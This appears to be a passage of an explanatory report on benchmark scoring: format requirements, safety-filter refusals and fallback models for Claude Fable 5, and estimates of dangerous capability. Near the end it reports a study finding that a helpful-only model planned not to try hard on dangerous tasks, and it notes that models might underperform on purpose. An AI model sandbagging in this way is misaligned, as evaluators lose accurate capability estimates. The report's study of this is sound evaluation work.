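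Later studies tried to find out where the loss comes from. Lee and colleagues tested ten models on mathematics, science and logic problems in four formats, and tried to credit correct answers even when the formatting was broken. All six open models did worse on average with a format than without one. Most of the loss came from asking for the format in the prompt, which lowered scores by 3.9 points on average. Constrained decoding, which blocks tokens that would break the format, lowered them by another 1.6.

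Three of the four commercial models lost no points on average when the prompt only asked for a format, but constrained decoding, in which software enforces the format, could still lower scores. GPT-5.4 nano gained 2.5 points on average from format instructions alone but lost 15.9 under constrained decoding, and its mathematics score in XML fell by 59 points. Its JSON scores stayed close to normal or improved, so the problem seems specific to how that model handles the other formats.

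In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) used 100 hard mathematics problems to separate the effect of JSON from the effect of a longer prompt. In one prompt, Fan asked for a detailed JSON response with fields for the known values, the approach, each step and its verification. In another, Fan asked for the same content in ordinary prose.

| Model | Short prompt, free reasoning | Detailed prose | Detailed JSON |
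|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

JSON made no difference to Sonnet's score. Haiku lost 8 points with the longer prompt and another 28 with JSON, largely because its responses hit the output limit. GPT-4o-mini still lost points with four times as many tokens. When the models could reason freely first and then convert the solution to JSON, Haiku and GPT-4o-mini recovered most of the points they had lost. Lee and colleagues found that this also worked for open models.

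Fan argues that formatting and reasoning compete for a model's limited capacity, so only models close to their limits lose accuracy. The results for Sonnet and Haiku fit this poorly. The two models were almost equally accurate without a format, yet one lost nothing and the other lost 36 points. Fan acknowledges that accuracy alone doesn't predict which models will be affected, but without another measure of spare capacity the explanation is hard to test. Some evidence suggests that stronger models are affected too. Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, fell from 96.2% to 91.0% when it answered in JSON, a difference of seven answers out of 133.

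Lee and colleagues also tested Haiku 4.5 and found that answering in JSON did not lower its accuracy on mathematics. Fan's problems were harder, and Fan's JSON template required long responses that often hit the length limit. These differences probably explain most of the disagreement. A format that leaves no room for reasoning lowers accuracy even more. When Fan forced GPT-4o-mini to submit its answer as a tool call, the model wrote no reasoning first and its accuracy fell from 60% to 10%.

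Format requirements therefore do lower scores, but far from always. Fan cites a study by Yuan and colleagues that found no causal effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios. Recent commercial models often lose almost no accuracy when the prompt is clear and they have enough room to reason. Small open models are more likely to lose several points, so a mathematics test that requires JSON may partly measure how well they can solve a problem and format the answer at the same time.

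### Separate scores for content and compliance

Instead of choosing between the two positions, an evaluator can give each response one mark for its content and another for compliance with the format. If the share of responses with correct content is c and the share in the correct format is f, the share s that have both must satisfy

$$\max(0,\; c + f - 1) \le s \le \min(c, f)$$

If 80% of a model's responses have correct content and 90% have the correct format, the share that are correct in both respects can be anywhere from 70% to 80%, so the evaluator has to count it separately. Someone choosing a mathematics tutor would look at the share with correct content, while someone connecting the model to an invoice system would look at the share correct in both respects.

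Chen and colleagues come close to this, since their strict score requires the right field names and their second score does not. Aider, by contrast, counts an exercise as solved only if the edits reached the files, so some formatting failures already lower its main figure.

Another option is to test compliance on tasks designed for it and to be lenient about format elsewhere. *Task-Aware Evaluation and Error-Overlap Analysis for Large Language Models* (Madhyastha, 2025) scored 17 models this way. On instruction-following tasks, a program checked requirements such as length and punctuation, and compliance ranged from about 69% to 86%. On mathematics tasks, another program compared numerical values, so a fraction and an equal decimal could both count as correct. But compliance on one kind of task may not predict compliance on another, so these tests can't replace a format check on the tool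 calls or patches that a developer needs.

Scoring format and content separately can't recover an answer that the format prevented the model from finding. Haiku's 52.5% in JSON already measures content, because Fan could read every completed response, so no change in the marking would bring it back to 88.7%. An evaluator has to rerun the test without the format to learn what the model can do without it.

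Sometimes the marker also has to guess the intended answer. Renaming "function_name" to "name" doesn't change the call, but adding a missing argument supplies part of the answer, so Chen and colleagues allow only the first repair. A misquoted line in a patch is harmless if only one line in the file resembles it. If several do, a marker who picks the right one is doing part of the code fix for the model.

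For some tasks, following the format is part of the task. If a user asks for a summary of at most 50 words, a 200-word summary doesn't meet the request, even if every sentence in it is accurate.

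## How did different rules score Claude Fable 5 when it refused?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with safety filters that blocked almost all questions about biology and many about computer security. Organizations that tested the model in its first weeks therefore had gaps in their results, which they handled with different rules. On one science test, Fable 5 came second under one rule and 94th under another.

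### Refusals in the API, switches in the apps

Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which a small group of customers can use with fewer safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Fable 5's extra safeguards are classifiers that look for requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and AI model development. They screen each prompt before Fable 5 receives it, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch. Some blocks came after Fable 5 had started answering. Of the 305 refusals that Okonkwo and colleagues recorded on MedXpertQA Text, 39 contained substantial medical reasoning and the other 266 were empty.

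When a request to Fable 5 was blocked, the result depended on how the request was sent. In Anthropic's own apps, including its coding program Claude Code, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. In the API, which most evaluators use, the same request returned only a refusal. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that switching is on by default in the apps, while API customers have to turn it on and configure it.

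Okonkwo and colleagues had read that blocked requests fall back to Opus 4.8, but all 1,945 refusals in their eight medical tests came back under Fable 5's name. They took this as a sign that the filter did not behave as Anthropic had described. A simpler explanation is that their requests did not include the fallback setting.

Using a fallback model to answer refused questions can change a score greatly. On RareBench, where models give the likeliest diagnoses for a list of symptoms, Fable 5 refused 1,115 of 1,122 cases. Its first diagnosis was correct in 0.36% of all cases, compared with 27.4% for Opus 4.8, which refused none. With Opus 4.8 as a fallback, Fable 5 would have scored about 27%, nearly all of it from Opus 4.8's answers.

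Evaluators who tested Fable 5 in Claude Code got an answer to every task but could not tell from the text which model had written it. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, Claude Code logged each switch to Opus 4.8 as a separate event. Evaluators had to search the logs for these events and set aside the tasks that Opus 4.8 had answered.

The API response shows which model produced it. Anthropic documents a field that names the model, a marker at the point where one model took over from another, and a list of every attempt. But after a fallback, the API sends later turns of the same conversation straight to the fallback model for about an hour. These turns have no marker, because Fable 5 did not decline them. A harness that counts only markers would therefore attribute one turn of a long task to Opus 4.8 and the rest to Fable 5.

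Other technical details can change the scoring rule without the evaluator noticing:

- If the fallback model is overloaded, the API returns the original refusal, so a run meant to produce a composite score can include some refusals scored zero.
- Inspect has an option that turns on the fallback and records which model wrote each response. According to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, it works only through Anthropic's own API. On Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, Inspect ignores the option and gives a warning.
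- Some refusals have no recommended fallback. One filter blocks requests for the model's internal reasoning, and a prompt that asks for a "reasoning" field in JSON can trigger it. A benchmark that asks for such a field so that people can check the model's work could lose answers under either rule.

### What evaluators published in June

Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5 before its release, with Opus 4.8 as the fallback. Fable 5 scored 64.9 points on the Intelligence Index, which then combined ten tests (Artificial Analysis, 2026). This put it in first place, nearly 5 points ahead of the best model from any other company. Opus 4.8 answered about 8% of the tasks, mostly science questions. Artificial Analysis disclosed this rate but did not publish a strict score alongside the composite.

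The 8% fallback rate could account for nearly all of Fable 5's 5-point lead. If Opus 4.8 earned 60% of the available marks on the fallback tasks, scoring them zero would have lowered Fable 5's score by nearly 5 points. This is a rough estimate because the index combines tests with different weights and types of score.

Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, looks safer. Fable 5 scored 53%, with Opus 4.8 answering the 9% of questions that Fable 5 refused. Opus 4.8 alone scored a little under 46%. If Opus 4.8 did as well on the refused questions as on the rest, it contributed about 4 points, and Fable 5 would still lead with 49% if refusals counted as wrong. In the worst case, Opus 4.8 got every refused question right, and Fable 5's own answers earned only 44%, less than Opus 4.8 scored alone.

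Anthropic had said that fallbacks occur in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This is consistent with the higher rates in tests, because most Fable 5 users don't ask graduate-level science questions.

Vals AI, another independent testing company, also used Opus 4.8 as a fallback. Its *Claude Fable 5* (2026) attributes this to the high rate of refusals and lists the tests most affected: Terminal-Bench 2.1, in which models work from a computer's command line, and the question sets GPQA, MMLU Pro and MMMU. Vals AI published a second set of scores that counted every refusal as a failure.

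On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% with the fallback, which put it in second place, and 55.56% without it, which put it in 94th. Yet its overall score on the Vals Index fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%, presumably because few tasks in that index involve biology or cybersecurity. A model can therefore be almost unusable in one field with little effect on its average over many tests.

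Agents' Last Exam tests models on long tasks with results that can be checked. Its evaluators ran Fable 5 in Claude Code and separated the tasks it completed alone from those in which Opus 4.8 did some or all of the work. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* gives the following pass rates.

| Tasks | Fable 5 | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed by Fable 5 alone | 22.8% | 23.8% | 15.8% |
| Diverted to Opus 4.8 | 17.6% | Not given | Not given |
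| All | 22.0% | 24.0% | Not given |

The article also reports that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks, which doesn't fit these numbers. With 35% of tasks diverted, the overall pass rate would be 0.65 × 22.8 + 0.35 × 17.6, or 21.0%. To get 22.0%, the diverted share would have to be about 15%, or between 13% and 17% allowing for rounding. The two figures may measure different things. For example, the 35% could be the share of tasks refused at least once in several runs, and the 15% the share of single runs that Opus 4.8 took over. GPT-5.5 is ahead either way, but it's unclear how often Fable 5 did the work itself.

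The drop from 22.8% to 17.6% seems to come mostly from the switch to a weaker model, rather than from the diverted tasks being harder. If the comparison scores cover the same tasks, as they appear to, GPT-5.5 did at least as well on the diverted tasks as on the others.

Fable 5 was blocked on all 200 tasks in ProgramBench, a coding test, according to BestHub's *How Fable 5 Refused All 200 Questions Yet Still Ranked First*. A chart in *Claude's Benchmark Problems* also shows a fallback rate of 100%. Fable 5's strict score is therefore zero, and it has no accuracy on answered questions because it answered none. Any first-place ranking must have come from the fallback model's answers.

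Endor Labs, a software security company, also tested Fable 5 on 200 security-related coding tasks and got no refusals. Its tasks require the model to write safe code, whereas the filter blocks exercises in taking compiled programs apart, according to BestHub. So a test's general subject is a poor guide to how much of it a filter will block. Fable 5 still lost points for missing answers on Endor Labs' test, because it had more timeouts than the company had ever recorded.

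Tessl, which sells tools for coding agents, used common support. It dropped the 26 tasks that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 completed, and compared the models on the other 917. Fable 5 led by 92.9 to 92.0, but this lead depends on the exclusion. If Tessl had scored the refusals as zero, Opus 4.8 would have needed an average of only 32 out of 100 on those 26 tasks to overtake Fable 5, far below the 92.0 it averaged on the rest.

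The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of abstract reasoning, did not publish a verified score for Fable 5. Anthropic required users to let it keep their prompts for 30 days, and the foundation did not want to expose its private questions.

### What two scores reveal

An evaluator who runs a test with a fallback can calculate both scores from the same run, as long as the logs identify which model answered. The strict score counts the fallback's answers as failures. Write f for the share of tasks on which the fallback stepped in, a for the tested model's success rate on the tasks it completed alone, and b for the success rate on the tasks with a fallback. Then

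$$\text{strict} = (1-f)\,a \qquad\qquad \text{composite} = (1-f)\,a + f\,b$$

and therefore

$$a = \frac{\text{strict}}{1-f} \qquad\qquad b = \frac{\text{composite} - \text{strict}}{f}$$

Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) has the numbers for this calculation. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on September 1, 2026, and Vals AI tested it with Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 as fallbacks. The largest effect was on SRE Bench (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running).

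| | SRE Bench | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 262 | 267 |
| Tasks with a fallback | 195 | 23 |
| Composite score | 22.90% (60 tasks) | 85.02% (227 tasks) |
| Strict score | 10.69% (28 tasks) | 79.03% (211 tasks) |
| Solved by Fable 5.1 alone | 28 of 67 (42%) | 211 of 244 (86%) |
| Solved with a fallback | 32 of 195 (16%) | 16 of 23 (70%) |

More than half of the solved tasks in Fable 5.1's composite score on SRE Bench needed a fallback. Fable 5.1 solved 42% of the tasks it was allowed to finish, but neither published score shows this rate.

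The gap between Fable 5.1's 42% and the Opus models' 16% doesn't establish how much better Fable 5.1 is at this work, because the filter may have sent the Opus models harder tasks. If someone ran the Opus models on the 67 tasks that Fable 5.1 completed alone and they also solved 28, the models would be equally good on those tasks, and the gap would come entirely from the difference between the two sets of tasks. The published results are compatible with this and with a large gap in ability.

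The two success rates also don't cleanly separate what each model contributed. A filter can stop Fable 5.1 partway through a task, after it has done useful work, and the task still counts as a failure in the strict score. In the composite score, the same task can count as a success even if neither model would have completed it alone.

Without a filter, Fable 5.1 could have scored anywhere from 10.69% to 85.1%, depending on how many of the 195 blocked tasks it would have solved. The composite score is also not an upper limit on what it could do without a filter.

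When an evaluator publishes both scores but not the number of refusals, readers can still work out a range for that number. On GPQA Diamond, Fable 5's composite score was 37.6 points higher than its strict score, so Opus 4.8 must have answered at least 37.6% of the questions. It cannot have answered more than 44.4%, because Fable 5 got 55.6% right by itself. Opus 4.8 was therefore right on between 85% and 100% of the questions it answered. Fable 5 was right on between 89% and 100% of the others, so it ranked 94th because of refusals rather than wrong answers.

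The scoring rule can also determine which of Anthropic's models ranks higher. Vals AI (2026) tested Claude Opus 5 in July, with Opus 4.8 as a fallback.

| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Fable 5.1 | Opus 5 | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| With fallback | 85.02% | 84.64% | Fable 5.1 |
| Fallbacks scored as failures | 79.03% | 81.27% | Opus 5 |

If both models had 267 tasks, Fable 5.1 leads by one task under the first rule, and Opus 5 leads by six under the second. Neither lead is large enough to show which model is better, and Vals AI also ran Opus 5 at a lower effort setting on this test. But a customer who won't set up a fallback has some reason to prefer Opus 5, which costs half as much per token.

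A model can refuse tasks and still get the same score under both rules. Opus 5 triggered fallbacks on two other tests, Finance Agent v2 and CyberBench, but its published scores didn't change. The most likely reason is that Opus 4.8 failed the tasks it took over, so they counted as failures under either rule.

Fable 5.1 scored 67.87% on the Vals Index, or 66.85% when fallbacks counted as failures. Its scores on two legal tests also fell by about a point under the stricter rule. Fable 5 scored 75% on the index in June, but Vals AI's page for it now shows 66.54%, apparently because the index has changed. Comparing the two models' release-day scores would therefore suggest a decline that probably didn't happen.

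### One model name, several filters

*Claude's Benchmark Problems* warned in June that any score measured with the classifiers on describes "a moving target". The classifiers changed twice in the next two months.

Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June and restored access on July 1 with a new cybersecurity classifier. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) recalls that many users thought the model had become dumber. Within a day, an outside tester showed that the model was the same and that a classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

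Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* compares the two versions on tests that allowed the fallback.

| Test | June | July |
|---|---|---|
| APEX-SWE, connecting software systems | 61.33% | 59.33% |
| APEX-SWE, finding faults from monitoring data | 69.67% | 50.33% |
| APEX-Agents, professional services | 43.6% | 43.3% |

Fable 5's average across the two parts of APEX-SWE fell from 65.5% in June to 54.8% in July. Mercor attributes the drop to the new classifier, which flagged more harmless coding and debugging requests. A fallback model reduces the points lost to a stricter filter, but the composite score still falls because the weaker model answers more of the requests. Fable 5 kept first place, since Opus 4.8 scored only 45.3%.

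The second change made the filter more permissive. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 7, 2026), Anthropic says it chose to launch Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked rather than delay the release by weeks or months. The launch filter had a wide safety margin, so it also blocked requests that were very probably harmless. Anthropic then rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block, retrained it, and reported about 85% fewer biology-related fallbacks across its products. Questions about health, lab results and textbook biology were now much more likely to get through, but virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked.

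The medical results from July were therefore measured with a filter that is no longer in use. If Fable 5's 222 refusals on MedQA also fell by 85%, about 33 would remain. With the same accuracy on answered questions, its strict score would rise from 79.7% to about 94%, still below GPT-5's 96.0%. This estimate is speculative because Anthropic measured the 85% drop on its users' requests, not on exam questions.

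Refusals were still common in professional biology in September. LatchBio, whose benchmarks test the analysis of biological data, ran Fable 5.1 on all of them on the day of its release, for a total of 10,552 runs. The model answered only 7 of 100 tasks in one test, TxBench-PP, and refused every long-horizon task. It never refused tasks about model organisms such as zebrafish and mice, and it readily wrote code to clean up data. LatchBio found it hard to compare Fable 5.1 with Opus 5 in numbers, because so few tasks remained and their difficulty varied, so it described individual tasks instead. In one, Fable 5.1 identified that a tool's default setting would let through DNA changes that were too small to count, and Opus 5 did not. Such examples can't show how often one model does better than the other.

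LatchBio also found that the software around the model affects how often it refuses. It ran Fable 5.1 in two agent harnesses, programs that let a model run commands and read files. On SpatialBench-Verified, the model refused 49.3% of the time in a harness called Pi and 16.8% of the time in Claude Code, which capped its strict accuracy at 50.7% and 83.2% respectively. Fable 5.1 refused more often in Pi on every benchmark LatchBio tested, but Opus 5 refused more often in Claude Code on all benchmarks except those on biosecurity. An evaluator therefore can't pick one harness that minimizes refusals for every model.

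One possible reason is that Anthropic's classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, and different harnesses put different text in front of the model. The timing of the refusals fits this explanation. On biosecurity tests, most refusals came almost instantly, which suggests that the classifiers reacted to the question. On the other tests, most came after the model had begun its analysis, typically after four commands and about 1,900 tokens of output. In 40% of these cases, the model had opened an .h5ad file, a format for biological data.

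*GlobeBench* (Saban, Bannur and colleagues, October 2026) tested 20 models, including Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, on the same 1,632 tasks. In each task, the model had to predict how a simulated environment, such as a database or a text game, would respond to an action. *GlobeBench* used no fallback and scored refusals as failures. Cybersecurity filters caused nearly all the refusals.

| Model | Refused | Strict accuracy | Accuracy on answered tasks |
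|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 80.2% | 7.29% | 36.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40.9% | 21.63% | 36.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 64.0% | 15.93% | 44.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 41.4% | 26.35% | 44.9% |

From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, strict accuracy tripled and the model rose from 18th place to 10th, but accuracy on answered tasks stayed the same. The two Opus models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. The strict scores therefore rose because the newer models answered more tasks. Fable 5.1 may still be more capable than Fable 5, because it answered 964 tasks instead of 323. If the additional tasks were harder, equal accuracy would mean that the model had improved.

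Opus 4.8, an older model without these refusals, scored 20.04% on the same test, nearly three times Fable 5's score. If Saban and colleagues had used it as a fallback, Fable 5's score would have been much higher, but most of it would have come from Opus 4.8's answers.

### How evaluators score Fable 5.2

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* gives it 65 points on the Intelligence Index and first place. Readers can see from the words "Default Fallback" in the model's label that this is a composite score. The label is clearer than a footnote, but it doesn't show what share of the tasks went to another model, so readers can't work out how many of the 65 points came from Fable 5.2's own answers.

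With the default setting, the API chooses a fallback model based on the type of refusal. Anthropic currently sends blocked requests about biology, chemistry and AI development to Opus 5, and those about offensive cybersecurity to Opus 4.8, so up to three models may have contributed to the score. Anthropic can change which fallback it recommends, so a later run under the same label could give a different result even if Fable 5.2 and its filters stayed the same.

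Fable 5.2's 65 points are almost the same as the 64.9 that Fable 5 scored in June, but the index has since changed its tests. When Opus 5 came out in July, Fable 5 with fallback was already at 60 points, one behind Opus 5, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. Benchmarks also don't share one rule for scoring Fable 5.2's blocked responses, which Kelly and colleagues counted as failures in *Humanity's First Exam*.

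## How can one find out whether a model that refuses could do the task?

A refusal is evidence about willingness, or about a filter, and says little about ability. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows why:

$$\frac{P(\text{able} \mid \text{refusal})}{P(\text{unable} \mid \text{refusal})} = \frac{P(\text{refusal} \mid \text{able})}{P(\text{refusal} \mid \text{unable})} \times \frac{P(\text{able})}{P(\text{unable})}$$

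Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 60% chance that a model knows enough to answer a certain virology question. If a filter that reacts only to the subject blocks the question, the estimate should stay at 60%, because the filter blocks it equally often whether or not the model knows enough. If the model instead answers wrongly, the estimate should fall to 17%, assuming that a model with the necessary knowledge misses such a question 10% of the time and a model without it 75% of the time.

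A refusal can suggest that a model is able to do the task. Anthropic said in its launch announcement for Claude Fable 5 that it added new filters because the model was good enough at cybersecurity and biology to help people cause serious harm. But those filters also block easy requests, and presumably some that are too hard for the model, so refusing any single question is only weak evidence that the model could answer it. Better evidence has to come from cases where the model responds.

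### Harmless questions that need the same skill

If a model refuses a question about a dangerous virus, an evaluator can ask about a harmless one that requires the same knowledge. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports the company's tests of Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, describes such a test. Anthropic and the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics gave several Claude models 1,000 unpublished variants of the shell of an adeno-associated virus and asked them to estimate how likely each was to assemble into a working shell. This type of virus causes no disease and is often used to deliver gene therapies. Mythos 5 had the highest median score in every version of the test.

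The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus, though Anthropic calls the test "necessary but insufficient" as a sign of that ability. A failure would have been more informative than a success, because a model that can't predict whether a shell will assemble is unlikely to design a new virus, while one that can may still fail at the many other steps.

Harmless tests can also badly underestimate the difference between two models on a harmful task. On the coding test SWE-bench Verified, Mythos 5 scored 95.5% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88.6%, a gap of about 7 points. Another test asked for a working attack on the part of Firefox that runs web programs, with some of the browser's defenses removed. Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of 250 attempts and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%, a gap of about 80 points.

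Anthropic's strongest evidence that Mythos 5 might replace rare experts in biology also came from a harmless task. Six biologists, three of them plant disease specialists, each worked with an expert in language models and had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops against an imaginary engineered fungus. Two of the three teams without a plant disease specialist did better than all three teams with one, which Anthropic took as a sign that Mythos 5 had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. Non-specialists would take the top two places one time in five by chance alone. The result fits Anthropic's reading, but six teams are too few to rule out that specialists still had a moderate advantage.

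An evaluator outside Anthropic could not have tried this with Fable 5 in June, because its filter blocked almost all of biology, including the harmless parts.

### Other attempts at the same question

A model that refuses a question may answer it when asked again, as Fable 5 did with some reworded questions in *The LALA Benchmark*. A correct answer to another version is good evidence that the model could have answered the one it refused, provided the rewording did not make the question easier.

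One success is weaker evidence of ability when the model could easily have succeeded by luck. A model that guesses blindly on a question with four options has an 82% chance of getting it right at least once in six attempts. By contrast, a program that passes a long series of hidden tests is hardly ever a lucky guess.

Anthropic used a model's best attempts in this way to explain a low score that refusals had not caused. In one test, models had to speed up the training of a small language model, and each made about 30 attempts. Opus 4.8 averaged a 33-fold speed-up, compared with 51-fold for its predecessor, Opus 4.7. Its records show that it usually stopped after one round of follow-up improvements and judged the result good enough. Its best attempts came close to its predecessor's best, so Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.8 had the ability but did not use it consistently. Those best results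 are unlikely to be luck, because every counted speed-up had to pass correctness tests.

Repeating a task helps little if a filter blocks it every time. ExploitBench tests how far a model gets towards a working attack on each of 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts. The model probably made ten attempts at each flaw, in which case the safeguards flagged every attempt on at least 38 of the 41. The three remaining attempts are too few to show how the model would do on the whole test.

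### Running the test without the safeguards

The most direct method is to remove the safeguards and run the test again. With a closed model, only the developer or someone the developer gives access to can do this.

Switching off the filter may not be enough, because developers also train models to decline harmful requests. Anthropic therefore runs some tests on a "helpful-only" version, which no longer declines such requests after further training. It used a helpful-only version of Mythos 5 for its tests on known biological weapons, because the normal version tended to lose marks by refusing. The normal version was good enough for most of its tests on novel biological weapons, which use less alarming tasks such as the virus shells.

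A helpful-only version differs slightly from the model customers use. This one came from an earlier stage of training, and Anthropic did not directly compare its performance with that of the final Mythos 5, though it expected the dangerous abilities to be broadly similar. The extra training could also have changed the model's skills in ways that nobody measured.

The training had not removed all reluctance either. Anthropic used another model, Claude Mythos Preview, to look for refusals and half-hearted work in 2,440 records of dangerous-ability tests, 1,700 of which came from the helpful-only version's biology tests. A researcher then read the nine records with the most suspicious scores. In six of them, the helpful-only model considered refusing but decided to make a full effort. In two, its reasoning included a plan not to try too hard at a dangerous part of the task. Anthropic could not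 tell whether this made those two answers worse, and it judged the effect on its conclusions to be small. Nine out of 2,440 is a small share, which supports that judgment, but the check would miss any cases that the grading model did not notice.

A model might also do badly on purpose, for instance to avoid the restrictions that a strong result would bring. So even when a model never refuses, a low score may not mean it can't do the task.

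### Mythos 5 and Fable 5

Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offer the clearest comparison because they differ only in their safeguards and have the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which determine how it responds). A gap between their scores therefore can't come from a difference in knowledge or skill, although chance and differences in test conditions can still contribute. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the newest pair the same way.

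The table shows the tests for which Anthropic reported both scores in June, plus ProgramBench. Fable 5's scores include answers from its fallback, Opus 4.8.

| Test | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 95.5% | 95% | 88.6% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 80.3% | 80% | 69.2% |
| OSWorld-Verified (using a computer) | 85.0% | 85.0% | 83.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.0% | 84.3% | 82.7% |
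| ProgramBench | 84–93% | Not reported | 79–88% |

In ProgramBench, a model gets a finished program and its documentation, and has to write new source code that behaves the same way. Anthropic left out 34 of the 200 tasks because the original programs failed too many of the hidden tests. On the other 166, Mythos 5 passed 84% to 93% of the hidden tests, depending on whether it had one working session or up to five. Anthropic published no score for Fable 5 because its cybersecurity filter blocks this kind of task. The model behind Fable 5 can therefore pass most of the tests, even though Fable 5's strict score is zero.

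We can also use the two models to estimate how many of the refused questions Fable 5 could have answered. On GPQA Diamond, Fable 5 refused at least 37.6% of the questions in Vals AI's run. In Anthropic's test, Mythos 5 got 5.9% of all the questions wrong. Even if all of those errors were on questions that Fable 5 refused, Mythos 5 answered at least 84% of the refused questions correctly. The two testers may have used different prompts, so the true figure could be a little lower. Fable 5's strict score of 55.56% at Vals AI is therefore a very poor estimate of what the model knows about science.

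The effect is smaller on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Fable 5 hit a refusal in 20.9% of its attempts, and Opus 4.8 finished those. If Fable 5's success rate in the attempts it completed alone matched Mythos 5's, about 70% of the attempts Opus 4.8 finished were successful. That is below the 82.7% Opus 4.8 scored on the whole test, perhaps because the blocked tasks were harder or because taking over another model's work is difficult. Chance could also explain part of the gap.

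The successors differ slightly more on a newer version of the test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports Terminal-Bench 4.0 scores of 60.9% for Mythos 5.1 and 55.8% for Fable 5.1. The 5-point gap is about twice its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

In September, Anthropic also published ProgramBench scores of 87.6% for Fable 5.1 and 86.3% for Fable 5. These aren't comparable with the June scores, because Anthropic now counted only the hidden tests that the original program passes. It gives no fallback rate for these runs. In a separate experiment, several copies of Fable 5.1 worked together on the same tasks. Opus 5 stepped in at least once in 72% of those runs but wrote fewer than 1% of the turns. Someone who read only the 72% figure might think Opus 5 had done most of the work.

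The Fable score measures what an ordinary customer gets, while the Mythos score measures what the model can do. Anthropic draws the same distinction in its June report. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, for example, a Fable 5 customer should expect 84.3% if Opus 4.8 takes over after refusals, and at most 79.1% without a fallback. Only the few organizations with access to Mythos 5 could get 88%.

Readers can easily mix the two up, because Anthropic's main results table often gives a score for only one model. It lists 59.0% for Mythos 5 and nothing for Fable 5 on Humanity's Last Exam, and only Fable 5's score on the coding test FrontierCode. Few sessions involve a fallback, and Anthropic says Fable 5 performs as well as Mythos 5 in the rest, so most customers would notice little difference, though a virologist or a security tester would notice it all the time.

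### When a zero makes a model look safe

A refusal scored as zero makes a model look weak in a league table but safe in a test of dangerous abilities, where a low score is good news. Anthropic's launch announcement reports that Fable 5 made no progress on tests of cyberattacks when the filter blocked its responses and no fallback took over. This is a good result for the filter, but it does not measure what the model itself could do.

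Results on ExploitBench show how large the mistake would be. The test divides an attack into 16 measurable steps. With the safeguards off, Mythos 5 averaged 10.44 steps and took full control of the target for more than half of the 41 flaws. Its average rose only to 10.75 when the harness prompted it to continue whenever it stopped early, so stopping early had barely lowered its score. Opus 4.8 averaged 5.56. According to Anthropic, Fable 5 with a fallback performs almost exactly like Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks. The same weights can therefore look harmless, moderately capable or very dangerous, depending on how refusals are handled.

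The cautious choice between the lower and upper bounds on a score is also reversed when the score measures danger. To avoid overrating a model in a league table, one uses the lower bound, which is strict accuracy, but to avoid underrating a danger, one has to use the upper bound, which treats every refusal as a possible success. With 407 of 410 attempts flagged, the upper bound is at least 99% even if the model failed the other three, so the test of the filtered system gives almost no information about how dangerous the model is.

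A developer who tested only the filtered system might also conclude from a low score that the model had no dangerous ability and did not need the filter, even though the filter had caused the low score.

A model's abilities matter even if the filter works perfectly. Anthropic thinks that a sophisticated, well-funded state could have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's biological abilities without the safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. A risk assessment therefore needs separate estimates of what the model can do and how well the safeguards work.

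### How Anthropic and the British government test dangerous abilities

In Anthropic's biology tests from June 2026, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5 scored 56% on VCT, a set of multiple-choice virology questions with images. Human experts average 22.1%. Fable 5 with its launch filter would probably have scored close to zero on the same questions.

The helpful-only version also took two long tests on planning virology work, each scored from 0 to 1. It scored 0.77 and 0.91, and Anthropic considers anything above 0.80 notable. The 0.77 was slightly below Mythos Preview's 0.81. Anthropic did not take this as a loss of ability, because it found that the new model wrote shorter answers and skipped small steps that earn marks.

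Based on these results and on trials in which biologists and chemists used the model, Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as able to significantly help someone with basic technical training make a known biological or chemical weapon. It judged that the model could not yet replace the rare experts needed to make new ones, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models.

Anthropic reported Mythos 5's cybersecurity scores only with the safeguards off. It warns that its ExploitBench results may not be comparable with scores on public leaderboards, which can come from models with their usual safeguards on. For example, Anthropic lists OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 4.44 steps, less than half of Mythos 5's score. If GPT-5.5 had its safeguards on, some of that gap could come from refusals.

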